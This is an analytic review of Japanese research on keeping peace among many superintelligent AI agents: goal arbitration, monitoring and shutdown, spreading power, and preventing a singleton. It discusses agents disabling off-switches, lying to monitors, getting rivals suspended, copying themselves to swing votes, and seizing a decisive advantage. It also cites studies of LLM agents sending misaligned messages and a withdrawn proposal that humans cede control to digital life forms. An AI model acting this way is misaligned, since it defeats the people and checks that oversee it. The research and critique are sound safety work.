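# Peacekeeping conditions for a society of many superintelligent AI agents: the Japanese proposals and the evidence for them

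## The question, the researchers and the three conditions

The peacekeeping problem for an artificial intelligence (AI) society is what would stop many AI agents, each more capable than any person, from fighting one another. This is separate from whether AI will turn on people. Even if people designed every agent to be useful, the agents might still come into conflict because they share a limited supply of energy, land and computing hardware. A group of Japanese researchers has been working on the problem since 2018, and three answers recur in their writing: let the agents monitor and arbitrate one another's goals, spread power over many different agents, or keep any one agent from being able to dominate the rest.

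People have reason to care about such a conflict even if no machine is hostile to them. Agents that arm against each other put resources into attack and defence instead of the work people gave them, and any open fighting would happen where people live. Hiroshi Yamakawa, the AI researcher at the centre of this work, described the danger in *Understanding Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), an interview with the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology. He said that people with bamboo spears in a large field are very unlikely to wipe each other out, but that in a very small room with bombs, anyone who sets one off could kill everyone. Yamakawa thought ten people in that room could watch and trust one another, but he found it beyond comprehension to extend such trust to ten billion. He was talking about humans, but much of his later work on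 machines reads as an attempt to make the ten-person arrangement work for a population of any size.

Yamakawa also had a more hopeful reason. He wanted AI agents to arbitrate human disputes one day, and they couldn't do that well if they were at war with each other.

Yamakawa and Takahashi each gave a reason to expect many agents. In the same interview, Yamakawa pointed out that the first AI with human-level abilities could itself do AI research, and could soon create large numbers of other AIs to do research around the clock. Takahashi (2018) argued in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* that once highly autonomous machines exist, the economic gains from using them will spread them to virtually every part of society, where they will come to depend on people and on one another.

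### The researchers

The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative (WBAI) is a Japanese non-profit organisation founded in August 2015. *The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative* (Arakawa and Yamakawa, 2016) describes its purpose as supporting research toward AI with human-like cognitive abilities, based on the architecture of the entire brain. The goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a single system that can handle roughly the range of mental tasks a person can, including tasks its designers did not foresee. According to *The whole brain architecture approach* (2021), using the brain as a guide narrows the range of designs an engineer has to search. Yamakawa was the Initiative's chairperson by 2017 and signed the call for nominations to the WBAI Incentive Award 2026 as its representative. He told the Future of Life Institute that an AI modelled on the brain would more easily come to share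 human behaviour and values, and so would be easier to communicate with. The three conditions do not rely on that expectation and would apply to agents of any design.

Koichi Takahashi and his colleagues later founded the AI Alignment Network (ALIGN), in 2023. Alignment is the work of making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers, or people in general, intend. Takahashi, who chairs the network, works at Keio University and the research institute RIKEN and also belongs to WBAI. In his abstract for the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology's *WCCI 2024 Open Forum on AI Governance* (2024), he wrote that they founded the network because Japan had paid relatively little attention to the long-term risks of AI. In his slides for that talk, *Building an AI Safety Research Ecosystem in Japan* (2024), he listed Yamakawa among the directors and counted about a hundred active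 members in the network's online workspace. On 1 January 2026 the network opened an Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter, chaired by Yamakawa. In *Greetings on the Establishment of "Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter"* (2026), Yamakawa invited research on topics including AI immune systems, which are networks of AIs that would watch one another and quickly isolate or stop dangerous activity.

The condition that power be spread out comes from Kenji Doya, who runs a neural computation unit at OIST, and four co-authors, including the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. In *Social impact and governance of AI and neurotechnologies*, Doya, Ema and colleagues (2022) present two proposals. The first, from Russell, is that AI agents should keep learning what people prefer and never pursue a fixed goal as if it were everything people want. The second is to apply democracy's ways of preventing too much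 concentration of power to AI agents. The article treats the two proposals as largely independent, and only the second concerns relations among the agents.

Other people would probably have to build whatever these researchers propose. Yusuke Hayashi, a director of ALIGN, writes in *AIアライメントの新たな地平* ("New horizons in AI alignment", 2025) that AGI is being developed either in San Francisco or between Beijing and Shanghai, and that Japan lacks the strength to develop it alone.

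### The basic ideas

An agent is a system that perceives its surroundings, makes decisions and acts toward a goal without waiting for instructions at each step. For example, a passenger asks a self-driving car to get to the office by nine, and the car works out how. Takahashi suggested how long an agent can act without human direction as a rough measure of its autonomy.

An agent society consists of many agents that act on their own, communicate and share an environment. Doya and colleagues describe a small one made of real robots, the Cyber Rodents. Each robot looks for battery packs to recharge, and robots that meet can exchange the parameters of their programs by infrared light. A robot whose battery runs out leaves the colony permanently. A robot with a high charge is more likely to pass on its parameters, with small random changes. Over time the colony evolved reward functions that no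 engineer had written. These are the internal scores a learning machine uses to evaluate its own actions, and they drew the robots to batteries and to one another.

The Cyber Rodents came to value batteries through selection. An agent could also come to value such resources by reasoning, which is the more general worry. Instrumental convergence is the tendency of agents with different final goals to pursue the same means, such as survival and resources. Doya and colleagues give the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. It can't do that if it is switched off, so it has a reason to disable its off-switch, and perhaps to drive other customers out of the café to avoid delays. A robot with a different errand has the same reason to disable its switch. Takahashi similarly argued that being able to predict what will happen next helps an agent reach almost any goal, so agents of all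 sorts will tend to acquire processors, sensors and the means to act. Two agents with unrelated goals may therefore both want the same power station.

Such a contest can end with somebody winning outright. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the result a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. A world government with a monopoly of force would be a singleton, and so would an AI that had improved itself until nobody could resist it. Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to allow complete domination of the world. Takahashi defined it more exactly as having an effective answer to every move an opponent can make, like a chess player who wins whatever the other side does.

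A multipolar world has several powerful agents, none of which controls the others. Today's nuclear-armed states are an example. For AI, Takahashi imagined that governments might see the danger of self-improving machines and agree on a treaty to keep any system from gaining a decisive lead. A singleton would still be technically possible, and a shift in power or an act of terrorism could bring one about.

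In international relations, a balance of power is a distribution of power, or a habit of forming coalitions, that stops any one actor from dominating. Such a balance might preserve a multipolar world. European states, for example, repeatedly formed coalitions against Napoleon's France until they defeated it. Similarly, an AI agent with 40 per cent of the world's computing power would be weaker than all the others combined, but this would protect no one unless the others acted together in time.

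### Three conditions from three sources

Yamakawa set out his condition in 2019 in *Peacekeeping Conditions for an Artificial Intelligence Society*, a journal article reprinted in the collection *Artificial Superintelligence*. In the society he describes, every agent serves a common goal. Each agent breaks its share of that goal into sub-goals that suit its task, body and surroundings, and this network of sub-goals makes up its local values. Because local values differ, agents that share a goal can still get in each other's way. For example, two machines in the same valley may both need its only river, one to cool a factory and the other to water crops. Yamakawa's remedy is a distributed goal management system, in which the agents share, check, arbitrate and reassign one another's goals without a central controller.

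| Condition | Author and year | Threat it should remove |
|---|---|---|
| Agents monitor and arbitrate one another's goals | Yamakawa, 2019 | Conflict among agents that serve a common goal but have formed different local values |
| Many different agents share power | Doya and colleagues, 2022 | Misuse of power by a single AI program with unlimited control |
| No agent is able to dominate the rest | Takahashi, 2018 | One agent's decisive strategic advantage, and the singleton that would follow |

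Nobody published these three conditions as one list. The researchers knew each other's work (Takahashi cited Yamakawa in 2018, and Yamakawa thanked Takahashi for comments in 2019), but they were answering different questions. Takahashi's condition needs the most caution, because he was classifying possible futures of machine intelligence and identifying where they branch, and he did not recommend any of them. His paper describes the absence of a dominant agent as a feature of some of those futures, so treating it as a condition for peace goes further than he did.

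The three numbered conditions in Yamakawa's 2019 paper are for AI to keep the peace among humans, not among AI agents. The AI system must run continuously and stably, it must have some way to intervene in human societies on the basis of common values, and humanity must share at least a minimum of values. Yamakawa examined only the stability of the AI system, and he proposed monitoring and arbitrating goals to maintain it.

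The word "distributed" is also easy to misread. In the 2019 paper it means that the agents are in many places and act on their own. Yamakawa wanted this because an agent on the spot reacts quickly and because a scattered group survives the loss of some of its members. Neither reason has to do with dividing power. The parties to a dispute must obey the ruling of a third agent, and an agent whose goals look dangerous may be suspended or shut down for a time. On Yamakawa's account, these powers are safe because every agent serves the common goal in good faith. Without that assumption, little in the scheme would stop a coalition from using arbitration and shutdown against its rivals.

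Doya and colleagues come closest to a balance of power. They propose that several different kinds of AI programs with overlapping abilities check each other in committees or by peer review. This arrangement does not depend on a single common goal, but the diversity may make monitoring harder. Copies of one program could pass their internal states to each other, whereas agents of different designs need a common language, and an agent can hardly monitor goals it does not understand.

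Both schemes would fail against an agent with a decisive strategic advantage, which could ignore an arbiter's ruling or a committee's vote. A singleton would also end the fighting, but how people fared under it would depend on what it wanted. The case for preventing one therefore rests less on peace than on who would set the terms of that peace.

### The kinds of evidence

The evidence for these proposals is indirect. Yamakawa's 2019 paper is a thought experiment about agents sent to make a planet habitable, which can show that its assumptions are consistent but not that they are true. He has since examined what could go wrong in a society of digital life forms, meaning self-sustaining AIs that can be copied, stored, paused and restarted. The committees of Doya and colleagues and the AI immune system are institutional designs based on arrangements that work among people or inside bodies,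 and these may not work among AIs.

Takahashi drew on physical limits, such as the speed of light and the energy that computation requires. These are the firmest facts available, but they don't determine what an agent will do within those limits. Formal models address behaviour more directly, but they simplify it. In 2024, Takahashi described an ALIGN modelling project, then under way, to find out whether systems made up of humans, AIs and superintelligent AIs have stable solutions, and under what conditions. There is a long historical record of states coexisting without a common ruler, but states, unlike AI agents, cannot quickly copy themselves. Experiments with groups of AI agents study AI directly, but the agents in them are not superintelligent.

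No one has observed a society of superintelligent agents. Yamakawa's 2024 paper, *Proposing the Post-Singularity Symbiotic Researches*, assumes that people will be unable to control superintelligence as they wish. He acknowledges that experience is a poor guide to countermeasures because nothing of the kind has happened in human history.

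## A thought experiment: agents sent to remake a planet

Yamakawa's 2019 paper, reprinted in *Artificial Superintelligence*, begins with the concern that technology was giving more and more people the means to do enormous damage. Yamakawa thought that the United Nations, international law and peacekeeping forces had helped but had not ended war. He therefore proposed that a society of AI agents keep the peace for humanity. The agents would observe what individuals and groups value, provide them with benefits, arbitrate when their interests clash, and try to persuade and educate them.

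His three conditions for this were a stable AI system, a means of intervention and a minimum of values common to all humanity. He suggested the UN's Sustainable Development Goals as candidates for these values. The paper investigates only the first condition. Yamakawa argued that as AI gets faster, people can control less of what it does, so it has to remain stable without their help. But competition can break up a society of independent agents, just as it can a human one. Yamakawa (2018) had already argued, in *Fundamental consideration on future society with speed tolerances*, that social rules would have to adapt faster than ever and that people should therefore delegate some rule-making to AI.

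### From a common goal to rival groups

Yamakawa starts with a case in which no conflict can arise. A learning program searches for the setting that scores highest in a game by trying many settings in parallel on limited hardware. All the settings need the same processors, but that scarcity isn't enough to cause conflict, because a single planner decides what to run and when, and a setting has no goals of its own.

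Yamakawa then removes the planner. People on Earth send a group of agents to an unknown planet with orders to terraform it, or make it habitable for human settlers. The agents can manufacture more agents. Yamakawa admits this resembles science fiction and names novels by Stanisław Lem and James P. Hogan as precedents. He chose the setting because it simplifies the structure of human struggles and readers bring less personal history to it. He also thought everybody could readily agree on terraforming as a goal.

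The agents land and secure a supply of energy. They then spread out and act independently, to react quickly and help the group survive. Each agent breaks its part of the common goal into smaller goals until it has tasks it can do immediately. An agent near the pole might end up with sub-goals about ice, and one at the equator with sub-goals about soil. Their local values now differ, although every agent has followed its orders.

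Yamakawa next derives a drive to survive, without assuming any instinct. An agent that keeps changing its sub-goals solves nothing, so it acquires a sub-goal of keeping its local values stable. Over a slightly longer period it also starts to protect its hardware, because an agent that often breaks down is of little use. Almost all its other goals end when the agent achieves them or decides they are infeasible. Survival, resources and knowledge stay useful for as long as the agent exists, so the sub-goals of securing them never lapse. These instrumentally convergent sub-goals can therefore outlast the goals they were meant to serve, and they sometimes grow until they crowd out the work.

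The drive is weaker for software. Programs can move from one body to another, and a stored copy takes few resources to keep. The society preserves any program useful for the common goal and gives a restarted agent time to learn what has changed. If someone restarts a program that no longer has a use, the society shuts it down at once. Yamakawa grants that an accident or an enemy could destroy or alter a stored program before anyone restarts it. An agent that took this risk seriously would have some reason to guard its running copy.

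Agents that want to cooperate need to know one another's goals, which are hard to find out. But if the same design information determined both an agent's body and its goals, then agents that look alike probably want similar things. Agents in similar circumstances also tend to have similar interests. Similar agents therefore group together. A uniform team has few quarrels and divides up its work efficiently, which gives it an advantage over other teams and improves its members' chances of survival. The team's survival then becomes a sub-goal, and the members that fit in best do best, which makes the team even more uniform. Yamakawa notes that a change in the environment can hurt such a team badly.

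Two uniform teams that need the same limited resources will come into conflict. At first their members may just ignore, disfavour or block the other team, while favouring their own and communicating with it more. Each team then learns less about the other's goals just when it most needs to know them. Later both teams spend resources on attack and defence, and the terraforming suffers well before anyone destroys anything. At worst the struggle endangers the whole society. Yamakawa thinks competition can make agents better at the common task, but that it becomes dangerous when they put their effort into merely winning.

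Nobody in this story is malicious or has a bad goal. That is the most valuable part of the paper, because people often assume that agents with good goals will get along.

### What every agent would have to believe

Yamakawa argues that peace would hold if every agent could believe that "all other agents intend socially acceptable goals". A goal is socially acceptable if it contributes to the common goal and does not in practice conflict with any other agent's local values.

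The condition concerns what the agents believe about one another's goals, which may not match the facts. If all the goals are acceptable but the agents can't tell, each still has a reason to keep to its own kind and arm itself. If the agents all wrongly believe the goals are acceptable, two of them will run into a conflict for which neither has prepared. A workable scheme has to ensure both that the goals are acceptable and that the agents believe they are.

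To meet the ideal, an agent must be able to commit to socially acceptable goals, exchange goals with other agents, and understand the goals it receives. Yamakawa sees three obstacles: unreliable communication channels, limited comprehension, and the amount of computation required. None of them concerns commitment, because he assumes that people program every agent to act in good faith, so that it doesn't pretend, lie or betray.

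#### Communication channels

The designers build channels into every agent, but these will sometimes fail. Yamakawa draws here on the CAP theorem, a result about systems that keep their data on several machines. The computer scientist Eric Brewer put the idea forward in 2000. The initials stand for three properties, which Gilbert and Lynch, in *Perspectives on the CAP Theorem*, define roughly as follows:

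- Consistency: every response is correct, as if one central machine were handling all the requests in order.
- Availability: every request eventually gets a response.
- Partition tolerance: the system copes with a network that may lose messages or split into groups that cannot reach each other.

According to the theorem, no system can guarantee all three. If communication can fail, the designer has to choose between guaranteeing an answer and guaranteeing that any answer given is correct.

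The proof carries over easily to the planet. Suppose a storm cuts agent P off from agent Q. Someone tells P either to flood a valley or to keep it dry, and P confirms the order. Another agent then asks Q what the plan for the valley is. Q has heard nothing from P, so its situation is the same whichever order P received. It can answer and risk being wrong, or it can wait, perhaps forever. More intelligence wouldn't help Q, because it lacks the information. Even when the network is working, if messages can take any length of time, Q can't tell a slow message from a lost one and may still give a wrong answer.

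Yamakawa keeps availability and partition tolerance, and accepts that agents will learn of one another's goals late. This is a sensible choice for agents that have to act on the spot. It does mean that an agent can know at best that the others' goals were acceptable when they last reported. (Takahashi used the same theorem for another purpose, to argue that an agent cannot gain an unlimited advantage by running many copies of itself.)

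Engineers can soften the choice by dividing a large system into parts and choosing differently for each, as Gilbert and Lynch describe. Yamakawa doesn't discuss this, but it would suit his society well. The agents could require up-to-date agreement before anyone diverts a river, but accept old information about who is surveying which hill.

#### Comprehension

Two agents may receive an identical goal and still act on it differently, because they differ in body, knowledge and capacity. Yamakawa uses "comprehension" to mean the ability to derive sub-goals from a goal and act on them. If someone tells a digging machine and a planting machine to prepare the valley floor, the digger may strip away the soil that the planter needs.

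Today's teams of AI agents, which run on large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, have this problem. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies 456 records of teams in which communication or deliberation broke down. In 98 of them, the agents interpreted the task, its terms or the required answer differently. An agent failed to clearly pass on something it knew in only 29. The most common fault, found in 186 records, was an agent contributing little or nothing.

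Agents can also be sure that they agree when they don't. In one of the cooperative puzzles in *PARLEY* (2026), two agents had to make their grids match. A checking tool reported one remaining difference, but both agents wrongly declared that the grids matched and blamed the difference on an error in the tool. They made this mistake even though they shared a goal and were confident in each other, much as Yamakawa's condition requires. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, describes a related weakness in agents, which could reason about their own interests but had trouble considering their partners' perspective.

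Superintelligent agents would presumably be much better at understanding one another, but their intelligence should help much less when information fails to reach them. *Global Coherence* (2026) formally describes how a team can be wrong even when every agent in it is right, and distinguishes such failures from a lack of ability. In its experiments, changing how the models reasoned did not remove these failures, but giving an agent the missing information did.

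#### Computational cost

Even if all messages arrive and every agent understands them, each agent must still check the others' goals against its own. When it finds a conflict, it has to change its local values in favour of the higher-priority goal or ask another agent to adjust. Yamakawa says this takes considerable computation, and a rough count supports this. A thousand agents make 499,500 pairs. If each agent has 20 sub-goals, every pair requires 400 comparisons, for a total of almost 200 million, and the agents keep revising their sub-goals. Checking pairs would also miss some conflicts among three or more agents. For example, any two machines that each draw 40 kW can share a 100 kW line, but three would overload it.

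In the worst case, far more computation is needed. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, studied agents that all receive the same reward, and so have no motive to cheat, but each see only part of the situation. They asked how hard it is to decide whether the agents have a joint plan that earns at least a given reward within a limited number of steps. For a single agent that sees everything, a computer can decide this in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. For two agents with partial views, the problem is complete for the class nondeterministic exponential time, so no polynomial-time method exists, and any method will most likely need doubly exponential time in the worst case. If a problem of size n takes 2^(2^n) steps, one of size 5 takes about four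 billion steps and one of size 6 about 18 quintillion.

Their proof turns a tiling puzzle into a planning problem. The puzzle is whether square tiles of certain types can fill a large grid so that neighbouring tiles always match. In the planning problem, two agents each see one position on the grid, but not the other's, and name a tile for it. The agents lose a point if their tiles break the rules, for example by failing to match when the positions are next to each other. They can be certain of never losing a point only if both follow the same correct tiling of the whole grid. Finding a perfect plan is therefore as hard as solving the puzzle, and the grid can be exponentially larger than the description of the problem.

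*Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) proves that the problem stays just as hard when the agents have a shared goal state to reach. It becomes much easier, though still hard, for one class of problems in which no agent's actions affect what happens to the others or what they observe. This suggests that putting agents in separate valleys would be a simple way to keep the peace, but the society would then lose much of the benefit of working together.

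These results are less damaging to Yamakawa than they may appear, because they concern the best possible plan in the hardest cases, and a peaceful society needs only a tolerable plan in ordinary ones. Much of the difficulty also comes from the agents' inability to pool what they see, so better communication would reduce the amount of computation needed.

### The distributed goal management system

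Yamakawa proposes the distributed goal management system to address the three obstacles. Agents coordinate their local values through dialogue, and the system adds other functions for when dialogue is not enough.

If two agents conflict, a third arbitrates. It estimates how important and valid each agent's sub-goals are, based on how consistent they are with the common goal and how much they contribute to it. Both agents must comply with its ruling. If an agent's local values have drifted from the common goal and it cannot repair them itself, another agent works out new sub-goals and assigns them to it.

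Arbitration takes time, so the system also has emergency measures. Some agents monitor the local values of many others for sub-goals that are inconsistent with the common goal and might cause conflict. Every agent also checks its own values, which Yamakawa calls self-restraint. When a sub-goal looks questionable, the system can suspend the actions based on it or even temporarily shut down the agent. He compares this to aircraft safety engineering.

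Finally, the system assigns roles according to how well each agent understands the goal, because carrying out the goal, breaking it down, arbitrating and monitoring all require that understanding.

In this invented example, a generator in a remote crater supplies 100 kW. One agent melts buried ice for water and needs the full supply for ten hours. Another tends tanks of oxygen-producing microbes and needs the full supply for six hours tonight, or the tanks will freeze. Both do useful work, and each ranks its own work first. A third agent, which maps the terrain and doesn't need the generator, arbitrates. It estimates that waiting would delay the ice project by six hours, while a freeze would destroy three months of microbial growth. It gives the supply to the tanks for six hours and then to the ice melter for ten. The ice melter complies and replaces its sub-goal of melting tonight with one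 of melting from dawn.

Suppose instead that a monitoring agent notices the clash a minute before both machines switch on. There is no time for a hearing, so it suspends both. The generator is safe, but a suspension can settle a dispute in favour of whoever loses least by waiting. If the arbiter takes all night to decide, the tanks freeze, just as they would have if the ice melter had won.

Choosing an arbiter in this example is also difficult. The mapping agent is impartial because its work doesn't involve ice or microbes, but for the same reason it may know little about either. The agents that understand microbes best are likely to resemble the one that looks after the tanks. According to Yamakawa, agents favour others that resemble them, so these agents may side with it.

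Yamakawa thought the system was feasible, though he accepted that many technical problems remained. He pointed to multi-agent planning, a branch of computer science that has worked on joint plans since the early 1990s. The survey he relied on, *Cooperative Multi-Agent Planning* (Torreño, Onaindia and colleagues, 2017), is narrower than his proposal. It defines its subject as the work of agents that are "not self-interested" and have a common goal. In a typical problem, one truck takes raw material to a depot and another takes it on to a factory. In the formal model that most planning programs of this kind use, the agents have no individual goals.

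Torreño and colleagues list several open problems that Yamakawa would need to solve. The programs they review plan in advance and do little to handle execution, whereas his agents must plan and act at the same time in a changing environment. They also call it an "unstudied field" to plan for agents that share a goal but have their own preferences about how to reach it. Agents with local values seem to fit this description. The survey also found growing interest in planners that hide each agent's private information from the others, but a monitor that has to inspect local values needs access to such information.

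AI has advanced since 2017, and today's agents plan and act in settings that those programs could not have handled, so the survey is little guide to what is possible now. It does show that both Yamakawa and the technical work he relied on in 2019 assumed the agents would act in good faith.

### Why people find peace harder

People can also share goals through language, and they still fight. Yamakawa thinks that much of the reason lies in biology.

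Death is irreversible for a living thing, so everyone clings to life, and many individuals trying to survive on limited resources will compete. Even hibernation wouldn't free people from the fear of death, he suggests, because they might never wake up, or might wake to find that society had forgotten them. An agent whose program is safely stored has less to lose.

Reproduction adds a second source of conflict. Animals that mate die out if the population of similar partners falls below a certain size. Members of a species therefore share a fate, so they sometimes help each other and compete with other species for resources. Agents can build successors completely unlike themselves, so Yamakawa sees no incentive for them to multiply their own kind.

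People also judge one another's goals by appearance and shared experience. They can state their goals, but a listener cannot verify that they mean it. Contracts help, but one organisation still cannot confirm what another intends. Yamakawa, citing the theory of offensive realism, writes that almost every nation keeps an army because of this uncertainty. He writes that agents built with the same communication devices and a common goal would not need to suspect one another, except in cases of failure or hacking.

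He overstates the contrast. His own agents learn to protect their hardware, and they sort themselves into groups by appearance. He calls this tendency "particularly strong" in humans, so the difference is one of degree. His point about reproduction is also doubtful. An agent may not need a mate, but it has a good reason to copy itself, because a copy would share its local values and work for them. It could also make copies much faster than any animal can breed. The exception for hacking is large too, because once the agents know that an attacker has altered one of them, but don't know which, every honest agent has reason to suspect the others.

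Copying also undermines majority voting. Suppose ten agents vote on a plan and reject it seven to three. If one of the three supporters then makes five copies of itself, the plan passes eight to seven, although no agent has changed its mind or learned anything. Yamakawa concludes that counting programs is pointless. He adds that giving each piece of hardware a vote would make somewhat more sense, but the hardware may have no opinion. One person, one vote works for humans because each mind is tied to one body. He wants agents, instead of voting, to draw on diverse experience to propose many different plans, predict as accurately as possible how much each would contribute to the common goal, and choose the best. That makes sense if the agents agree on the predictions. If they disagree, he says only that they should send the dispute to an arbiter.

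### If the agents do not act in good faith

Yamakawa explains how agents with one goal and honest intentions could still end up fighting, and he describes an institution that might stop them, but he offers no simulation or proof. He concludes that the agents will be able to go on trusting one another if people can build a practical goal management system. In the abstract, he reduces this condition to "an appropriate goal-management system" and writes that a stable AI system "will be achievable". He even contrasts his proposal with the philosopher Phil Torres's friendly supersingleton, which he says depends on future technology.

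This arrangement depends heavily on good faith, because a monitor can only inspect the local values that an agent reveals. An agent willing to lie could report harmless goals, exaggerate how much its work contributes, or get a rival suspended by accusing it of having dangerous sub-goals.

Li and Acquisti (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, provide some evidence of how AI agents behave when nobody guarantees their good faith. They examined 2,583 emails between agents running competing vending businesses in 20 simulated years of trading. The agents used 13 leading models, and no one had set out to provoke bad behaviour. The study's main classifier labelled 12.6 per cent of the emails as misaligned. Such emails appeared in all 20 runs, and about three quarters of the agents sent at least one during a run. Better-performing models were neither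 more nor less likely to send them.

Those agents worked for separate owners and had no common goal, so the study doesn't refute Yamakawa. But Li and Acquisti link the misconduct to scarcity in the business and to the behaviour of the other party. Yamakawa's agents also face scarcity, and once they split into teams they face rivals too. Whether a common goal at the top would keep them honest under that pressure is an open question, but Yamakawa assumes from the start that they act in good faith.

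Designers also can't assume that well-behaved agents will make a well-behaved society. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) studies teams that pursue a business goal and weren't designed to get around the models' safety training. These teams get more done than individual agents but behave worse, which makes them a poor model for a peacekeeper.

Yamakawa could reply that he was specifying what to build, since these agents, unlike humans, are designed. He did recognise failure and hacking as exceptions. The monitors and the emergency shutdown would give some protection against a few faulty agents if the others are sound and can recognise the fault. This reply is reasonable for a fleet that a single organisation builds and sends to an empty planet, but weaker for agents on Earth, where rival companies and governments build them and have not agreed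 on a goal.

### Who chooses the arbiter

The paper says that "another appropriate" agent arbitrates but gives no procedure for choosing that agent, and Yamakawa has already ruled out the obvious method, a vote among programs. The designers could appoint arbiters in advance, but conditions on the planet may destroy an arbiter's hardware, and the other agents would then have to agree on a replacement.

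Agreement of this kind is a well-known problem in computing. Gilbert and Lynch recount a 1985 proof that no procedure can guarantee it if messages may take any length of time and even one machine may crash. In practice, engineers accept a weaker guarantee. If the network eventually settles down for long enough, and fewer than half of the machines crash, the rest can reach agreement. Most working systems do this through an elected leader, and Yamakawa's agents could choose arbiters in the same way. The procedure counts machines, which are harder to multiply than programs, so it partly avoids the problem of copies. If a storm cut the society in two, however, only a side with more than half of the machines could safely appoint an arbiter, so after an even split neither side could. These guarantees also cover only machines that stop working, not machines that send false messages.

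An honest arbiter can still be wrong. Suppose the mapping agent in the crater overestimates how much cold the microbes can stand and awards the first ten hours to the ice melter. Both parties must obey, and the tanks freeze. The monitors report nothing, because they look for sub-goals that are inconsistent with the common goal, and the arbiter only made a bad forecast. The agent in charge of the tanks may have known that the forecast was wrong, but the paper gives it no way to appeal.

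Yamakawa's scheme offers some ways to deal with this. It assigns roles by comprehension, so it could take arbitration away from an agent whose forecasts keep failing. His call for a variety of plans and accurate predictions would also support getting a second opinion before any irreversible ruling. Shutting down the wrong agent does limited harm if its program can be restarted, but the frozen tanks can't be restored. A second opinion is worth little, though, if it comes from an agent of the same design with the same mistaken idea about microbes. Yamakawa warned that uniform teams cope badly with a changing environment, and the same applies to a uniform panel of judges.

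He came closest to addressing who controls the arbiter when he discussed how to start the system. He wrote that part of it could start as conventional AI with human operators, but that someone would then have to prevent those operators from influencing its rulings for their own purposes. He left that problem for later work. In a 2024 follow-up, *Sustainability of Digital Life Form Societies*, he acknowledged that even a society of highly autonomous AIs is not guaranteed to avoid hostile interactions.

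## A problem analysis: societies of digital life forms

Yamakawa's 2024 follow-up, *Sustainability of Digital Life Form Societies*, began as part of a longer and much bolder paper. *Life revolution scenario* (2023), which Yamakawa wrote with Yutaka Matsuo of the University of Tokyo, proposed that humanity hand over control of technology to a society of digital life forms and that people voluntarily retire in favour of these successors. Yamakawa and Matsuo submitted the paper to a journal but later withdrew it. Yamakawa then reworked the first half for a 2024 conference on robot ethics. The shorter version drops the call for people to retire and presents the digital society as a stable foundation for human society.

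In the 2019 thought experiment, peace depended on an institution called the distributed goal management system, and the agents served a mission people had given them. The two later papers keep the institution and expand Yamakawa's argument that digital beings lack several features that make living things fight. They also replace the mission with survival, a goal the agents would supposedly have anyway.

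### A diagram from failure studies

The method comes from failure studies, a field that looks for common patterns in accidents to help prevent them. In *ヒューマンエラーはなぜ起こる* ("Why human errors happen"), Yotaro Hatamura (2009) described several patterns from Japanese industry. In one, which he called "local optimum, overall worst", the people in charge of each part do what is best for it without understanding the whole.

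Hatamura had also worked on a tool to help design engineers expand and deepen their ideas. Mase, Kinukawa and colleagues (2002), in *Mechanical Design Support System Based on Thinking Process Development Diagram*, built the tool around a diagram that separates what a machine must do from the tasks, the solutions and their implementation.

Yamakawa and Matsuo's diagram has 17 numbered problems on the left and 17 matching solutions on the right. The top problem is how to escape the risk that the holders of powerful technology will destroy one another, and perhaps all life with them. Yamakawa and Matsuo break this down step by step into seven concrete problems that come from biology, such as the limited computing power of brains. In the middle of the diagram, they match each of these seven with a feature of digital life. They then combine the seven answers, step by step, into a solution to the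 top problem.

The top problem has two parts. The first is that whoever controls powerful technology must be intelligent enough to govern it. People control tigers and elephants because people are cleverer, and according to the analysis, human control is likely to become unstable once AI is cleverer still. Human brains can't catch up, because children's brains resemble their parents', whereas a digital society could test new designs in simulation and build whichever it chose. The second part is competition for resources among beings that multiply exponentially, which leads to struggle.

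A diagram like this can show that every problem has a conceivable solution. That is nearly enough for a machine, but agents, unlike machine parts, can refuse a solution that doesn't suit them. The analysis includes no test of whether agents would accept its solutions. The diagram also has no place for new problems that the solutions create.

### Four causes of struggle

People have always fought over resources, but Yamakawa and Matsuo think fighting is now too dangerous for those who have technology, because a nuclear winter or an engineered virus could devastate all life on Earth. They give four main causes of struggle and an answer to each.

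People and animals prefer those who resemble them in appearance, attitudes and beliefs. This preference holds groups together but makes them intolerant of outsiders. As in the 2019 paper, the authors trace it partly to reproduction. They expect digital life forms to lack it because they could draw on every design in their society to build offspring unlike themselves. That freedom is not enough to support the expectation, because the agents in the thought experiment also had it and still formed uniform teams.

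Unreliable communication is another reason to stick to one's own kind, and it also causes suspicion. A being clever enough to wonder what others intend will distrust them if it can't find out, and distrust spreads. Yamakawa and Matsuo again point to offensive realism, the theory that states seek dominance partly because they are uncertain of each other's intentions. Digital life forms could exchange much more information, much faster, and could even share memory, but they concede that this "may not always be sufficient". One reason is that agents can still lie over a good channel. Governments can reach each other within seconds and still doubt each other's intentions. Shared memory is more promising, because an agent that could read another's plans directly wouldn't have to take its word for them, unless the other kept different plans elsewhere.

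The third cause is that each individual optimises for itself. A living thing has to act at once with limited brainpower, so it does what works in its own surroundings. The authors argue that this selfishness helped life as a whole survive while populations had little effect on each other, but no longer does once a fight between two groups can destroy everyone. This is close to Hatamura's "local optimum, overall worst". The remedy is some planning for the whole, which the goal management system would provide. Brains are too slow to do the computation this requires, but the authors expect digital minds to have plenty of computing power.

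Extra computing power would help with ordinary disputes but would do little for the hardest joint planning problems, where a slight increase in size can multiply the number of steps by billions.

Finally, intelligent individuals try to stay alive all the time. A society needs some active members to last, but not all of them at once. Living things cling to life anyway because death is permanent. Digital life forms can stop and restart, so most of the population could sleep and be woken only when needed. Yamakawa and Matsuo add that these agents wouldn't have to seek society's approval the way people do, because an agent that is awake knows that society needs it.

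The right-hand side of the diagram shows tolerance of different designs and coordinated activity together producing cooperation. It also includes thrift, because sleeping agents use few resources and stored data needs less upkeep than a population of living copies. At the top is a society that designs, builds and wakes varied individuals on demand, and so remains stable in a changing environment.

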